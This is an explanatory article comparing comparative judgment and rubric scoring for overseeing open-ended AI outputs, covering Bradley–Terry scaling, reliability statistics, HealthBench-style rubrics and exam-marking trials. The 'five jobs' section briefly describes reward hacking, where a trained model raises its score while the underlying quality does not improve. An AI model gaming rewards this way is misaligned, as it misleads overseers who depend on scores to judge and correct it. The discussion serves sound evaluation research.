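# Comparative judgment and rubric scoring for overseeing open-ended AI outputs

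## What are the two methods, and what does an overseer need from them?

Comparative judgment and rubric scoring are two ways of judging work that has no answer key, such as an essay, a research report or a legal memo. In comparative judgment, a judge looks at two pieces of work and picks the better one. A statistical model, most often the Bradley–Terry model, then uses many such choices, usually from several judges, to place every piece on a scale. In rubric scoring, a judge scores one piece at a time against written criteria that carry points or levels. Education researchers have compared the two methods for decades. AI developers now use both to judge the output of language models. The judge may be a person or another language model, which researchers call an autograder.

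*CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu et al., 2026) applies both methods to reports by AI research systems, which search the web and write up what they find. One example is an assessment of Japan's market for elderly consumers from 2020 to 2050. Report A estimates total demand under three scenarios and warns that the forecast depends heavily on assumptions about income and spending. Report B divides older people by age, income and living arrangement, and suggests what each group might buy, such as home care and delivery for those who live alone and travel for active retirees.

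To score Report A by itself, a judge marks it from 1 to 5 on each criterion written for the task. One criterion might be whether a spending estimate states the population it covers and the assumptions behind it. To compare Reports A and B, the judge chooses one of five verdicts, from clearly worse to clearly better, on questions such as whether the scenarios or the consumer groups serve the task better. Wu and colleagues divided quality into five categories. They scored responsiveness to the query one report at a time, judged reasoning, synthesis and nearly all of readability by comparison, and used both methods for evidence.

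They split the work this way because each method leaves out information an overseer may need. An overseer is anyone who must decide whether to rely on AI output, send it back or train a model on the verdict. From a high rubric score for Report A, a reader can't learn what it offers that Report B lacks. Comparing the two reports shows which is better, but both may still fail to meet the basic requirements.

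### Kinds of rubric, and how judging goes wrong

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three types of rubric by how finely they divide quality. A holistic rubric yields one overall level. An analytic rubric gives separate scores for separate dimensions, such as structure and accuracy. An atomic rubric is a checklist of yes/no items, so the judge decides only whether the work has each feature, not how much of it. British exam boards call a rubric a mark scheme and the examiner who applies it a marker. Machine-learning papers use "pairwise" for judging two outputs together and "pointwise" for judging one output alone. Pointwise judging doesn't require a rubric, since a judge can give a report 7 out of 10 on instinct.

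Reliability is how far repeated or independent judgments of the same work agree. *Assessing extended writing*, a 2017 Chartered College of Teaching article, compares it to kitchen scales, which should show about the same weight each time for the same bag of flour. The article is by the director of education at No More Marking, which provides comparative-judgment software. Validity is how far the scores reflect the quality assessors want to measure. An examiner could count a pupil's successful basketball shots very reliably, but the count would not be a valid measure of the pupil's writing. Long essays resemble the writing people do at work, which helps validity, but markers often disagree about them.

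Some of that disagreement comes from severity, a judge's tendency to give lower scores than other judges for the same work, and some comes from the rubric's wording. The article quotes the exam board AQA, which calls for "compelling" writing in its top band and "highly engaging" writing in the next band down. Two careful markers can easily draw the line between those in different places.

Rubric scoring is also open to the halo effect, in which a judge's overall impression of a piece influences the scores on individual criteria. A judge who likes Report A may mark up its evidence without having checked it. Scores on five criteria may then largely reflect one overall opinion, even though they look like separate findings. Something similar happens in exam marking. *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement* (Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs, 2022) describes research in which examiners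 who marked geography papers reported going back over their decisions once they saw the total.

### Where comparative judgment came from

The mathematics of comparative judgment dates from 1927, when the Chicago psychologist Louis Thurstone published *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. Thurstone started from the fact that an observer who compares the same two handwriting samples several times will not always pick the same one as better. If each sample wins half the time, the two belong at the same point on the scale, and the more often one beats the other, the further apart they are. The law therefore gives a scale for qualities that no instrument can measure. Thurstone had children's drawings and English composition in mind as well as handwriting.

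Thurstone set out five versions of the law of comparative judgment, each with stronger assumptions than the last, and thought the simplest was suitable for "rather coarse scaling". Kelly and colleagues point out that educational assessment uses this version today. Thurstone also thought it safe to pool the choices of a group of judges only if prejudices for or against particular features of the work did not split the group.

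Later writers also credit Thurstone with the claim that people tell two things apart more consistently than they rate one thing alone. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of lawyers judging AI-written legal work, traces this claim to his 1927 paper. AQA's *Comparative Judgement* (2023) uses height as an example. Few people can guess a stranger's height correctly, but nearly everyone can see which of two people is taller. Thurstone's law does not establish the claim, because it converts choices into distances and does not compare choosing with rating.

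The claim is plausible for simple sensations. No More Marking's *What is Comparative Judgement and why does it work?* describes an online game with eight shades of purple, in which the company says most players get under half of the absolute judgments right and all of the comparisons. A commenter objected that people have no long practice in numbering shades of purple, whereas an experienced reader brings firm standards to a single essay. Kelly and colleagues point out that advocates call the psychological evidence plentiful but rarely cite anyone other than Thurstone and the psychologist Donald Laming. Thurstone worked with material that an observer can take in almost at once, while a judge of two long scripts has to remember the first while reading the second. Laming wrote that all judgments are comparisons, but added that they are "little better than ordinal". The colour game is weak evidence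 about judging 20-page reports, and only trials with long work can settle whether the claim holds there.

### Pollitt's case against marking, and why boards kept it

The proposal to replace marks with comparisons came from inside an exam board. In *Let's stop marking exams*, Alastair Pollitt (2004) argued that the purpose of an exam is to place performances in order of overall quality on a standard scale, and that this doesn't require marks. Boards rely on marks because examiners differ less when they add up many small ones than when they award a few large ones. Pollitt thought this consistency didn't justify its effect on the questions, which have to be ones that hundreds of markers can mark mechanically, even where a different question would test the subject better. He also saw no reason why a sum of small judgments should equal the large judgment that the exam is for. When senior examiners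 meet to set the boundary for an A, they read scripts at or just above the chosen mark that they think unworthy of the grade, and scripts below it that they think good enough.

Judging whole scripts against a verbal description of each grade would not solve the problem, in Pollitt's view, because every examiner imagines a different typical script for that grade. With two real scripts side by side, the examiner's private standard cancels out. A severe judge is severe on both, and the choice between them stays the same. (A judge who overvalues neat handwriting is another matter, since that preference favours one script over the other and does not cancel.)

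Pollitt could cite more than ten years of British studies using paired comparisons, though most of them checked whether different exams were equally demanding and did not grade candidates. The main worry was cost. In the marking time that exam boards then paid for, examiners could make about 10 comparisons per script. Pollitt thought about 25 would be safe, hoped that well-chosen pairings would bring the number below 20, and suggested using teachers' rankings or computer ratings to make up the difference.

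In later work Pollitt went further and argued that agreement among many judges is itself the best evidence of validity. Kelly and colleagues call this the "intrinsic validity" argument and say it is not enough to justify some of the uses that advocates propose. Jones and Inglis (2023) replied in *The validity of comparative judgement* on behalf of a research group that has worked on the method for a decade. They largely conceded the point, saying that validity needs empirical tests and that they had been running them. They were right to concede it, because judges can agree for poor reasons, such as all favouring the longer piece.

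Most British exam boards still mark scripts. AQA's reasons include cost and accountability. Comparative judgment is expensive because many judges must see every script. A candidate who wants to appeal also cannot easily find out what the judges based their choices on, and an algorithm is less familiar than a sum of marks. Yang and colleagues list transparency, consistency and a documented basis for each score as the corresponding advantages of rubrics.

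Detailed criteria do not always produce that consistency. England's national assessment of primary-school writing adopted "secure-fit" descriptors, which officials intended to be more precise than earlier ones. According to the Chartered College article, schools and regions applied them inconsistently, and teachers encouraged pupils to force in the techniques a grade required. The article's author had a competing method to promote, but the finding of inconsistency came from an outside analysis by Education Datalab.

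### How AI developers use the two methods

Comparisons entered AI development mainly as training data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose the better of two answers from a model. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, then train the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores higher. Direct preference optimization, a later technique, also learns from preference pairs. Some benchmarks use comparisons too, including GDPval, which covers professional tasks in many fields.

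Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, object that the single number from a conventional reward model is hard to interpret and misses the many qualities of a good answer. Rubrics can score those qualities separately. According to Chen and colleagues, rubrics were used mostly for evaluation before they became widely used as training rewards in 2025 and 2026. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes the simplest form. A rubric for one query lists yes/no criteria, a language model passes or fails the answer on each, and the reward is the fraction of criteria passed. An answer that meets 9 of 12 criteria earns 0.75.

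The best-known rubric benchmark is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025 to test how language models handle health conversations. In *Dissecting HealthBench*, Liu and Liu (2025) count 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria from 262 physicians across 60 countries, or nearly ten criteria per conversation. Most of the conversations are synthetic. Each criterion concerns one expectation, and *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) gives factual accuracy and appropriate escalation as examples.

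In the scoring described in *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), each criterion carries points, positive for desirable content and negative for errors and safety risks. Each criterion also belongs to one of five axes: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality or instruction following. An autograder decides whether the response meets each criterion. The score for a conversation is the sum of the points for all criteria met, divided by the highest possible positive total. For example, if the positive criteria add up to 20 points, and a response earns 14 of them but also contains an error worth −6, its score is (14 − 6) / 20 = 0.40. A model's overall score is the average across conversations, limited to between 0 and 1.

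Once physicians have written such criteria, other people can reuse them. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied HealthBench's criteria and grading instructions to 3,474 of the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results. It also checked its autograder against a sample of the 60,896 physician grades that HealthBench provides for 34 criteria shared across conversations.

Hisada and colleagues, however, found limits to reuse when they adapted 79 of the conversations for Japan. Some criteria assumed foreign emergency numbers, guidelines or drugs. In one case about cough syrup, changing only the drug's name would have penalized a true statement about the Japanese product. Even with the yes/no format, two physicians who judged the same response on the same criteria agreed only 75.6% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.51.

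The team then graded 18 models with both the adapted rubric and a plain machine translation. The two versions ranked the models in much the same order, but on the criteria the team had modified, 17.7% of verdicts differed between the two versions, compared with 7.3% when the autograder repeated its grading. The machine-translated rubric was therefore adequate for ranking models but much less reliable for identifying what a particular answer got wrong.

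### Five jobs of oversight

Whether a method is good enough therefore depends on what the overseer wants from it. The evidence on the two methods bears on five jobs:

1. Ranking outputs. The overseer has several answers, or several models, and needs them in order of quality. Only relative positions matter.
2. Deciding whether one output is good enough. A hospital that considers using a medical assistant needs to know whether its answers are safe, and "better than the other one" does not settle that. Comparisons can do this job only with an anchor, a piece of known quality that serves as a fixed point on the scale. Pollitt proposed scripts from earlier years for the purpose.
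3. Finding a specific fault, such as an invented citation or a wrong dose. A rubric directs the judge to the faults its author foresaw. Yang and colleagues warn that it may also draw attention away from whatever the author did not foresee.
4. Giving reasons. A developer who wants to fix a model, or a person who wants to contest a decision, needs to know what the verdict rested on. A criterion-by-criterion record supplies an answer, provided that the halo effect has not shaped the entries. A bare choice between two outputs supplies none.
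5. Supplying a training signal. Training takes judgments in very large numbers, and it puts pressure on them, because the model learns whatever earns reward. Pupils who shoehorned approved techniques into their writing were responding to the same kind of pressure. In AI the problem is called reward hacking: the score goes up while the quality it stands for stays where it was or falls.

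## How do comparisons and criteria become scores?

Suppose a third report, C, joins the two on Japan's elderly consumers. Judges prefer A to B in 7 of 10 comparisons and B to C in 7 of 10, and nobody has compared A with C. To put all three on one scale, the Bradley–Terry model gives each piece of work i a quality score, θi, and sets the probability that i beats another piece, j, at

P(i beats j) = exp(θi) / (exp(θi) + exp(θj))

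The predicted odds depend only on the difference between the two scores. The odds that i beats j, meaning the chance of a win divided by the chance of a loss, equal exp(θi − θj), so the logarithm of the odds is θi − θj. A's 7 wins and 3 losses against B give odds of 2.33, whose natural logarithm is 0.85, so A scores 0.85 above B. B scores 0.85 above C for the same reason. A is therefore about 1.7 above C, which corresponds to odds of 2.33 × 2.33 = 5.44, and the model predicts that A would beat C about 84% of the time.

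*Paired comparison methods* (Bramley, 2007) derives the model from the simplest version of Thurstone's law by replacing the normal curve with the logistic curve, which is easier to compute. The normal curve would give 85% for A against C, so the choice of curve hardly matters. The assumption of a single quality scale matters much more, because the two gaps can be added only if it holds. If judges compared A with C and chose A only 55% of the time, no three scores could reproduce all three results.

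In real data, pieces face different opponents and the results are never that consistent. The software starts with rough scores based on wins and losses, then adjusts them repeatedly until they make the observed choices as probable as possible. At that point, each piece's expected number of wins equals its actual number. A report that wins 6 of 10 comparisons against strong opponents therefore scores higher than one that wins 6 of 10 against weak ones.

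Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, note that, for a given set of pairings, the model can be fitted using only the number of wins per piece. Two sets of results over the same pairings produce the same scores if each piece has the same number of wins in both, even if it beat different opponents. The scores therefore don't show upsets, in which a poor report beats a good one, and an analyst has to look for them separately.

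A report that wins every comparison has no finite score, because raising its score always improves the fit to the data. Bramley says the results contain no information on whether such a piece is just off the top of the scale or a long way off. Software avoids this problem by moving the win counts slightly towards the middle. Hamilton and Tawn trace No More Marking's scores to a statistical package whose default setting treats 10 wins out of 10 as 9.7. Against ten equally good opponents, that would place the winner about 3.5 above them. The setting most affects the scores of the very best and very worst outputs, which is awkward for an overseer who wants to pick the best answer from a large batch.

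### What the scale leaves undefined

The judges' choices determine the distances between reports' scores but not the zero point, because adding 5 to every θ leaves the differences and the predictions unchanged. Software usually sets the average score to zero, so a score of 1.2 means 1.2 above the average of this batch. If every report in the batch had been worse by the same amount, the score would still be 1.2. Two batches with no comparisons between them have unrelated zero points, so their scores can't go into one ranking unless the overseer adds anchors to link them.

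The scale's unit depends on how consistent the judges are. Suppose careless judges prefer Report A to Report B 60% of the time, while careful judges prefer it 90% of the time. The reports would be 0.4 units apart on the careless judges' scale and 2.2 units apart on the careful judges' scale. A wide gap can therefore mean that the reports differ a great deal or that the judges were unusually consistent.

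Some choices do not fit any scale. Suppose the three reports have these qualities, on a scale from 1 to 3:

| | Evidence | Synthesis | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Report B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Report C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

A judge who always prefers the report that is better on two of the three qualities will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Cyclic choices like these are called intransitive. Each report has one win and one loss, so the Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same score and predicts an even chance for every pair. The scores are also equal if many judges make these choices 7 times out of 10, because each report then wins 10 of its 20 comparisons. The result looks like a three-way tie even though the judges had a clear preference in every pair.

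In a larger set, a cycle pulls the scores of the pieces in it closer together and leaves some results that don't fit the model. Analysts measure how often this happens with the cycle rate, the share of groups of three pieces in which the choices form a loop. Random choices would form a loop in a quarter of these groups. A low rate shows that a judge's choices fit a single order, though that order may be bad. Calculating the cycle rate doesn't require an answer key, so researchers also use it to check autograders.

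### Scale separation reliability

Each θ is an estimate with a standard error, which shrinks as comparisons accumulate. *Comparative judgement in education research* (Jones and Davies, 2023) explains that each comparison contributes information equal to p(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance of a win. The standard error is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. Ten comparisons with equally good opponents contribute 0.25 each, giving a standard error of 0.63. Ten comparisons with opponents that the piece should beat 91% of the time contribute only 0.08 each, giving a standard error of 1.1.

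The most common measure of reliability in comparative judgment, scale separation reliability (SSR), sets these errors against the spread of the scores:

SSR = (observed variance − mean squared error) / observed variance

The mean squared error is the average of the squared standard errors. Suppose the scores of 50 reports have a variance of 4 and the mean squared error is 0.8. SSR is then (4 − 0.8) / 4 = 0.80, so an estimated 80% of the variance is not measurement error. Jones and Davies give 0.7 as the usual threshold for acceptable reliability.

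Now suppose the same judges work with the same care on 50 reports that are more alike, and the variance of the scores is only 1.6. SSR falls to (1.6 − 0.8) / 1.6 = 0.50, although the judges are no worse. Adding a few terrible reports would raise it again. Several AI answers from one model to one prompt may differ very little, so a low SSR may reflect only their similarity.

SSR comes from Rasch measurement, a family of models for test scores. In *Scale Separation Reliability*, Verhavert, De Maeyer and colleagues (2017) examined whether it means the same thing in comparative judgment. They took 27 sets of comparative-judgment data, averaging 51 pieces and 28 judges per set, split each set's judges in half in up to 1,000 ways, and correlated the scores from the two halves. SSR matched these correlations well enough that the researchers accepted it as an estimate of how far two groups of judges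 would agree. The evidence was mixed on whether SSR also shows how close the scores are to the truth.

The test was fairly lenient. Verhavert and colleagues counted a gap of up to 0.3 between SSR and the correlation as small, which is a lot when the usual threshold is 0.7. The halves were also not fully independent, because the pairing software avoided pairs that other judges had already seen. Jones and Davies prefer the split-half correlation because it is easier to understand and SSR tends to be higher. They have occasionally found SSR above 0.7 and a split-half correlation below 0.7 in the same data. But a trustworthy split-half figure requires about twice as many judges and comparisons.

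### Misfit, and what to do about an odd judge

Misfit statistics identify unexpected outcomes that the scores don't show. For each comparison, the analyst calculates a residual by subtracting the model's predicted probability of a win from the outcome (1 for a win, 0 for a loss). If the model gave Report A a 90% chance of winning and A won, the residual is 0.1. If A lost, it is −0.9.

The usual summary for a judge, infit, is the sum of the squared residuals divided by the sum of p(1 − p), which is the total expected under the model. A value near 1 is therefore normal. Suppose a judge makes four comparisons in which the favourite's chances are 90%, 80%, 60% and 50%. If the favourite wins each time, infit is 0.46 / 0.74 = 0.62. If the judge reverses only the first choice, infit rises to 1.26 / 0.74 = 1.70. A related figure, outfit, gives each comparison equal weight, which makes it more sensitive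 to unexpected results between pieces that are far apart, according to *Misfit diagnosis*, a guide to Rasch statistics.

No More Marking's *Judge Infit* advises against relying on a judge's infit, a measure of inconsistency, until the judge has made at least 20 decisions, because one slip among four can make a careful judge look erratic. Above 20 decisions, the company treats an infit of 1.74 as a sign of inconsistency in primary-school judging and 1.29 in secondary-school judging, where texts are longer and there are fewer judges. In its national assessments, it leaves a judge out of the moderation stage if the judge's infit is more than two standard deviations above that of the others. It warns that infit is not reliable when AI has done most of the judging, and recommends using its figures for agreement between AI and human judges instead.

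Jones and Davies think the infit statistic has little value. They argue that the cut-off of two standard deviations is arbitrary, and that removing one judge and recalculating the scores may push another past it. They advise against reporting misfit at all, though they acknowledge that other researchers have found it useful. Their objection is convincing where a judge's infit value leads to automatic exclusion. Infit measures how far a judge is from the majority, and a judge who disagrees with the others about a research report may be the only one who opened the sources it cites.

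Misfit is easier to defend as a guide to what needs a second look. Analysts can add up the residuals for a piece of work as well as for a judge, and No More Marking suggests looking at scripts with an infit above 2, because judges have disagreed about them. An overseer with 500 AI outputs and time to reread 10 could reasonably start with those that have a high infit. Bramley also recommends grouping residuals to test for a suspected bias, such as examiners favouring scripts from their own exam board. The same check would show whether an autograder's surprising choices tend to favour answers from its own model family.

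Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, keep every judge but give some of them less influence. Their model, BT-σ, which dates from February 2026, adds one number per judge, σk, and divides the quality gap by it:

P(judge k prefers i to j) = exp(θi/σk) / (exp(θi/σk) + exp(θj/σk))

When two summaries differ in quality by 1, a judge with a σ of 0.5 prefers the better one 88% of the time, and a judge with a σ of 2 prefers it 62% of the time. The software estimates the qualities and the σ values together from the comparisons alone, with no human labels. Judges whose choices fit a common scale get a small σ and more influence on the result. The method needs several judges, because with only one, changing σ has the same effect as stretching or shrinking all the quality scores.

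The team tested BT-σ with eight open-weight language models of up to 9 billion parameters as judges. On 100 news articles with 16 machine-written summaries each, the rankings from BT-σ had an average correlation of 0.505 with human rankings. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model, fitted to the same judges' preference probabilities, reached 0.494, and a plain average of those probabilities reached 0.451. The gain over the ordinary model is small, and the ordinary model did slightly better on factual consistency.

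The best single judge, Google's Gemma 2 9B, reached 0.504, so the other seven added almost nothing. The σ values may be more useful than the improved ranking. On the news summaries, 1/σ correlated at 0.72 with how well each judge agreed with people, which would help an overseer identify weak autograders before paying for human judgments.

BT-σ favors consistent judges, but a judge can be consistently wrong. Qian and colleagues say that if most judges prefer longer answers, that preference may still affect the final ranking.

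### Why adaptive pairing inflates reliability

A hundred reports make 4,950 possible pairs. Jones and Davies recommend about ten times as many comparisons as pieces, or 1,000 here, so the choice of pairs matters. A pair whose pieces have a 53% and a 47% predicted chance of winning yields three times as much information as a pair with chances of 91% and 9%. In adaptive comparative judgment, which Pollitt proposed, the software therefore waits for some opening rounds and then pairs pieces whose scores so far are similar.

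Adaptive pairing can inflate SSR because early scores are partly luck. If all 100 reports were equally good and the judges flipped coins, about six reports would win all of their first four comparisons. Under random pairing, these lucky reports are then compared with reports that have ordinary records, lose half the time, and drift back towards the middle. Under adaptive pairing, they are compared with other lucky reports. They still lose half the time, but their scores stay high because their opponents' scores are also high. Unlucky reports stay low for the same reason. The scores spread out while the standard errors remain small, because close pairs count as highly informative, so SSR rises even though the reports do not differ.

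Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed the effect by simulation, getting SSR values above 0.8 from random data. Wheadon worked for No More Marking, a company that might have gained from a faster method.

Bramley and Vitello then tested adaptive pairing on 150 real essays from a 2014 GCSE English exam, which pupils in England take at 16. Each essay was a diary entry or blog post of about 500 words. Benton and Gallacher describe the design in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?* One group of 18 experienced markers judged adaptive pairs, with about 14 judgments per essay, and a separate group of 16 judged random pairs, with about 13 per essay. SSR was 0.97 for the adaptive pairs and 0.72 for the random ones.

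Bramley and Vitello also had judges compare some of the essays all against all, which let them measure how much adaptive pairing had stretched the scale. The corrected figure was 0.84, still above 0.72, so adaptive pairing may have produced some real improvement. But the adaptive scores predicted slightly less well than the scores from random pairing. A published SSR of 0.97 from adaptive pairing is therefore not evidence that comparative judgment is more reliable than marking.

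According to Hamilton and Tawn, the criticism changed how the software companies work. Digital Assess made its pairing less adaptive, and No More Marking stopped investigating its own adaptive scheme. Hamilton and Tawn regret this because close pairs carry more information. They blame the estimation method instead. They simulated assessments of 100 pieces over 20 rounds, 1,000 times for each combination of pairing scheme and spread of quality. The usual correction worked well for random pairs but left the scores too spread out for adaptive pairs.

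A different correction did much better. It adds a tiny fraction of a win in each direction between every two pieces, including those that were never compared. This restores some of the links between the top and bottom of the scale that adaptive pairing leaves out.

*Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single score for each piece with a range of plausible scores. An overseer can then estimate how likely a report is to belong in the top ten. The paper also proposes a successor to SSR that compares the spread of the scores with their uncertainty. In simulations, the new measure rose as the rankings became more accurate. However, the simulations used artificial data generated from known qualities, whereas human judges get tired and remember scripts they have seen before.

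Until such methods have been tested with real judges, pairing at random, as Jones and Davies advise, is safer whenever someone will rely on the reliability figure. Adaptive pairing is less risky for an overseer who only needs a rough order quickly.

### From criteria to a total

The arithmetic of a rubric is simpler. The judge gives the output a mark, x, on each criterion, the author of the rubric has given each criterion a weight, w, and the score is the weighted sum:

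Score = w1x1 + w2x2 + … + wnxn

With equal weights of 1, each of the three reports in the table above scores 6. If the rubric's author doubles the weight of evidence, A scores 9, B scores 8 and C scores 7. If the author doubles the weight of readability instead, B scores 9, C scores 8 and A scores 7. Report A moves from first place to last even though the judges' marks stay the same. In HealthBench, the weights are the points that physicians assigned to each criterion, so the physicians also influenced which model ranks first.

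Judges in comparative judgment also weight different qualities, but they don't have to state the weights. Jones and Davies cite research in which experts who marked the same students' essays valued different things, such as coverage of the content or the development of an argument. A rubric makes everyone use the same weights and states them openly, so others can dispute them. An overseer can also recalculate the scores with different weights to see whether the ranking changes, which is impossible with only a record of choices.

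Ranking reports by total score can't produce a cycle, because any set of numbers has an order. But the totals hide the kind of conflict between qualities that produced the cycle among the three reports. Adding scores also lets a strength make up for a weakness, so a report with an invented source can recover the lost points through good prose unless the rubric's author gives the fault a large negative weight or makes it an automatic fail.

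A criterion's stated weight can also differ from its influence on the ranking. If every report earns full marks for evidence, the ranking depends entirely on the other criteria, even if evidence carries half the points. Finding out what a rubric rewards in practice therefore requires checking how widely the marks on each criterion vary.

### Rescaling marks for severity

As Pollitt argued, a judge's severity cancels out when they compare two pieces of work. It does affect the marks they give, so the analyst has to adjust the marks for it afterwards.

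The simplest method rescales each mark using the marker's mean and standard deviation. Suppose Marker 1 gives an average of 24 out of 40 with a standard deviation of 4, and Marker 2 an average of 28 with a standard deviation of 6. A script that gets 28 from Marker 1 is one standard deviation above that marker's average, while a script that gets 31 from Marker 2 is only half a standard deviation above. The first script therefore ranks higher after rescaling, even though its raw mark is lower.

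Rescaling works only if the two markers had scripts of similar quality. If Marker 1 happened to get scripts from the weaker school, it would remove a real difference. Benton and Gallacher note that boards usually report the raw mark, even though on-screen marking systems already allocate scripts at random, which would make rescaling easy. When Benton and Gallacher rescaled the marks for the 150 essays, single marking became more predictive and closed part of the gap with comparative judgment.

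Many-facet Rasch measurement does the same job with a model. It treats the chance of each mark as the result of several influences, or facets, all on one scale:

log odds of level k rather than level k − 1 = quality of the work − difficulty of the criterion − severity of the judge − difficulty of step k

Suppose a report has an even chance of getting a 4 rather than a 3 from an average judge. A judge who is 0.5 more severe would give it the 4 only about 38% of the time. The software estimates each judge's severity from all of that judge's marks and allows for it in the final scores. Unlike the adjustment by mean and standard deviation, it can handle judges whose batches differed in quality, if enough of the work was marked by more than one judge to link them. Benton and Gallacher used a related model, which treated each marker as a separate test question and estimated how hard it was to get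 each mark from that marker. On their data, it did about as well as the adjustment by mean and standard deviation.

Neither method corrects for a judge who is severe only on certain kinds of work, such as informal prose. The many-facet model also overstates the precision of its scores when there is a halo effect, because it treats a judge's marks on different criteria as independent evidence.

### Why the reliability figures do not compare

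Studies of marking often report the correlation between two markers. Benton and Gallacher warn against comparing this correlation with an SSR, because reliability figures depend on the scale of the scores, and marks and comparisons produce different scales.

The two numbers also reflect different amounts of judging. A correlation between two markers shows how reliable one marker's judgment is, while SSR applies to a score that pools many judgments, about 13 per essay for the random pairs in the GCSE study. Pooling raises reliability whatever the method. By a standard formula, if two markers correlate at 0.6, the average of four such markers has a reliability of (4 × 0.6) / (1 + 3 × 0.6) = 0.86. Comparing an SSR of 0.86 with the correlation of 0.6 would therefore credit comparative judgment with a gain that averaging four markers could also produce.

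A correlation also ignores differences in severity. If one marker gives every script exactly 5 marks fewer than another, their marks correlate perfectly, yet a candidate's grade may depend on who marked the script. SSR relies on standard errors that the model calculates from its own assumptions, whereas the correlation comes from two people marking the same work. Benton and Gallacher therefore compared the methods by predictive value, using correlations between rank orders, which do not depend on the scale of the scores.

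## Which method is more reliable for the same marking time?

In most trials on student writing, comparative judgment and rubric scoring are about equally reliable when given the same marking time. Advocates of comparison usually point first to its high scale separation reliability (SSR). Verhavert, Bouwer and colleagues (2019) analysed 49 assessments in *A meta-analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement* and found that reaching a reliability of 0.70 takes 10 to 14 comparisons per piece, and reaching 0.90 takes 26 to 37. Two examiners' marks for the same history answers may correlate at little more than 0.5, so comparison looks much more reliable.

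By the same figures, ranking 100 reports with an SSR of 0.70 takes 500 to 700 comparisons, since each comparison counts towards two reports. An SSR of 0.90 takes 1,300 to 1,850. Reliability was more likely to level off when the judges were experts or fellow students than when they were novices. Once it had levelled off, many extra comparisons raised it very little.

Kinnear, Jones and Davies (*Comparative judgement as a research tool*, 2025) reanalysed 101 datasets from a range of fields and concluded that ten comparisons per piece are generally enough. They also recommend that researchers who use SSR as a proxy for agreement between judges require 0.8 rather than the usual 0.7.

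In *Evaluating Comparative Judgment as an Approach to Essay Scoring* (Steedle and Ferrara, 2016), the best-known American comparison of the two methods, judges took 94 seconds per comparison, while a rubric score took 119 seconds. About nine judgments per essay gave a reliability above 0.80. If this means that each essay appeared in nine comparisons, its share of the judging time was about 7 minutes, since each comparison covers two essays. That is enough time for three and a half rubric scores, which by the standard formula for pooling markers would also reach 0.80 if single scorers correlated at about 0.53. The two kinds of reliability figure differ, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the faster judgments did not reduce the total marking time needed for the same reliability.

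Steedle and Ferrara also found that comparison scores correlated slightly better than rubric scores with scores on a multiple-choice writing test. Such an advantage is hard to interpret unless both sets of scores took the same amount of work to produce.

### Ofqual's test on history answers

Ofqual, the exams regulator in England, ran one of the few studies that tried to compare the two methods at equal marking time. *Marking reliability studies 2017*, by Holmes, Black and Morin, used 60 answers to each of three questions from AS history exams, which pupils usually sit at 17. The questions came from three exam boards, were worth 12, 20 and 25 marks, and asked pupils to analyse historical sources or interpretations. Examiners find such questions hard to mark consistently, and the average correlation between two examiners' marks on these three was 0.52 to 0.54.

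For each question, 12 to 15 examiners each made 60 random comparisons online and also sorted paper copies of all 60 answers into a single order, using six or seven anchors as guides. For both tasks, they used a diagram of what makes a good historical analysis instead of the mark scheme. The marks came from a parallel study in which six to eight examiners marked each paper.

Comparison gave an SSR of 0.87 to 0.88, with 23 to 27 judgments per answer. Its rank order correlated at 0.84 to 0.86 with the order from the average mark. Holmes and colleagues tested which order was better by checking each against the candidates' marks on the other history paper. Averaged over the three questions, all three methods had a predictive value of 0.56 to 0.58. Marking did best on the AQA question (0.61, against 0.53 for comparison), and comparison did best on the Pearson question (0.66, against 0.62 for marking).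 So although comparison had an SSR near 0.9, it did not generally predict marks on the other paper better than the average of several examiners' marks did.

All of these scores used far more judging than an exam board could afford. Holmes and colleagues therefore drew 100 random subsets of the Pearson data for each amount of judging and recalculated the predictive value. It was about 0.47 for one examiner's marks and 0.54 for the average of two examiners' marks. Comparison matched single marking with about 130 judgments (4.2 per answer) and double marking with about 155 (5.0 per answer).

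A comparison took five minutes on average, or two and a half minutes per answer. At that rate, comparison needed 10.5 minutes per answer to match one examiner and 12.5 minutes to match two. Holmes and colleagues estimated that double marking takes up to 30 minutes.

The 30 minutes is an assumption, because the study did not record how long marking took. The examiners later reported that sorting the 60 answers had taken them between 4 and 40 hours, with a mean of 14.6 hours, or about 15 minutes per answer. Holmes and colleagues assumed that marking takes nearly as long. They accept that this may be a slight overestimate. Sorting requires going back to earlier answers repeatedly, which marking does not.

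The result depends heavily on this assumption. At 12.5 minutes, comparison is quicker than double marking only if a marker needs more than 6.25 minutes per answer, and it takes half the time only if a marker needs at least 12.5. The Pearson question was worth 12 marks. Cambridge researchers have estimated that markers take 7 to 9 minutes over a GCSE English essay worth 40. At 7 minutes per answer, double marking would take 14 minutes, hardly longer than comparison, and single marking would be quicker than its comparative equivalent. (Comparisons of the Pearson answers were also quicker than average, with a median of 3 minutes against nearly 4 for all three questions, so the true cost of comparison was probably lower too.)

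The small number of judgments is also a problem. Holmes and colleagues describe the statistical model as "right on the limit of fitting" at about 130 comparisons, and with fewer the predictive value fell steeply. The apparent advantage, in which 20% more comparisons helped as much as a second examiner, occurs just above the point where this drop begins. A board that planned for exactly five judgments per answer would risk scores that mean very little, and Holmes and colleagues say it would need a safety margin.

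The resampling favoured marking in one way. Each simulated marker apparently marked all 60 answers, so a marker's severity could not change the order of the answers. In a live exam, different examiners mark different pupils, so a pupil can rank lower because their examiner was harsher.

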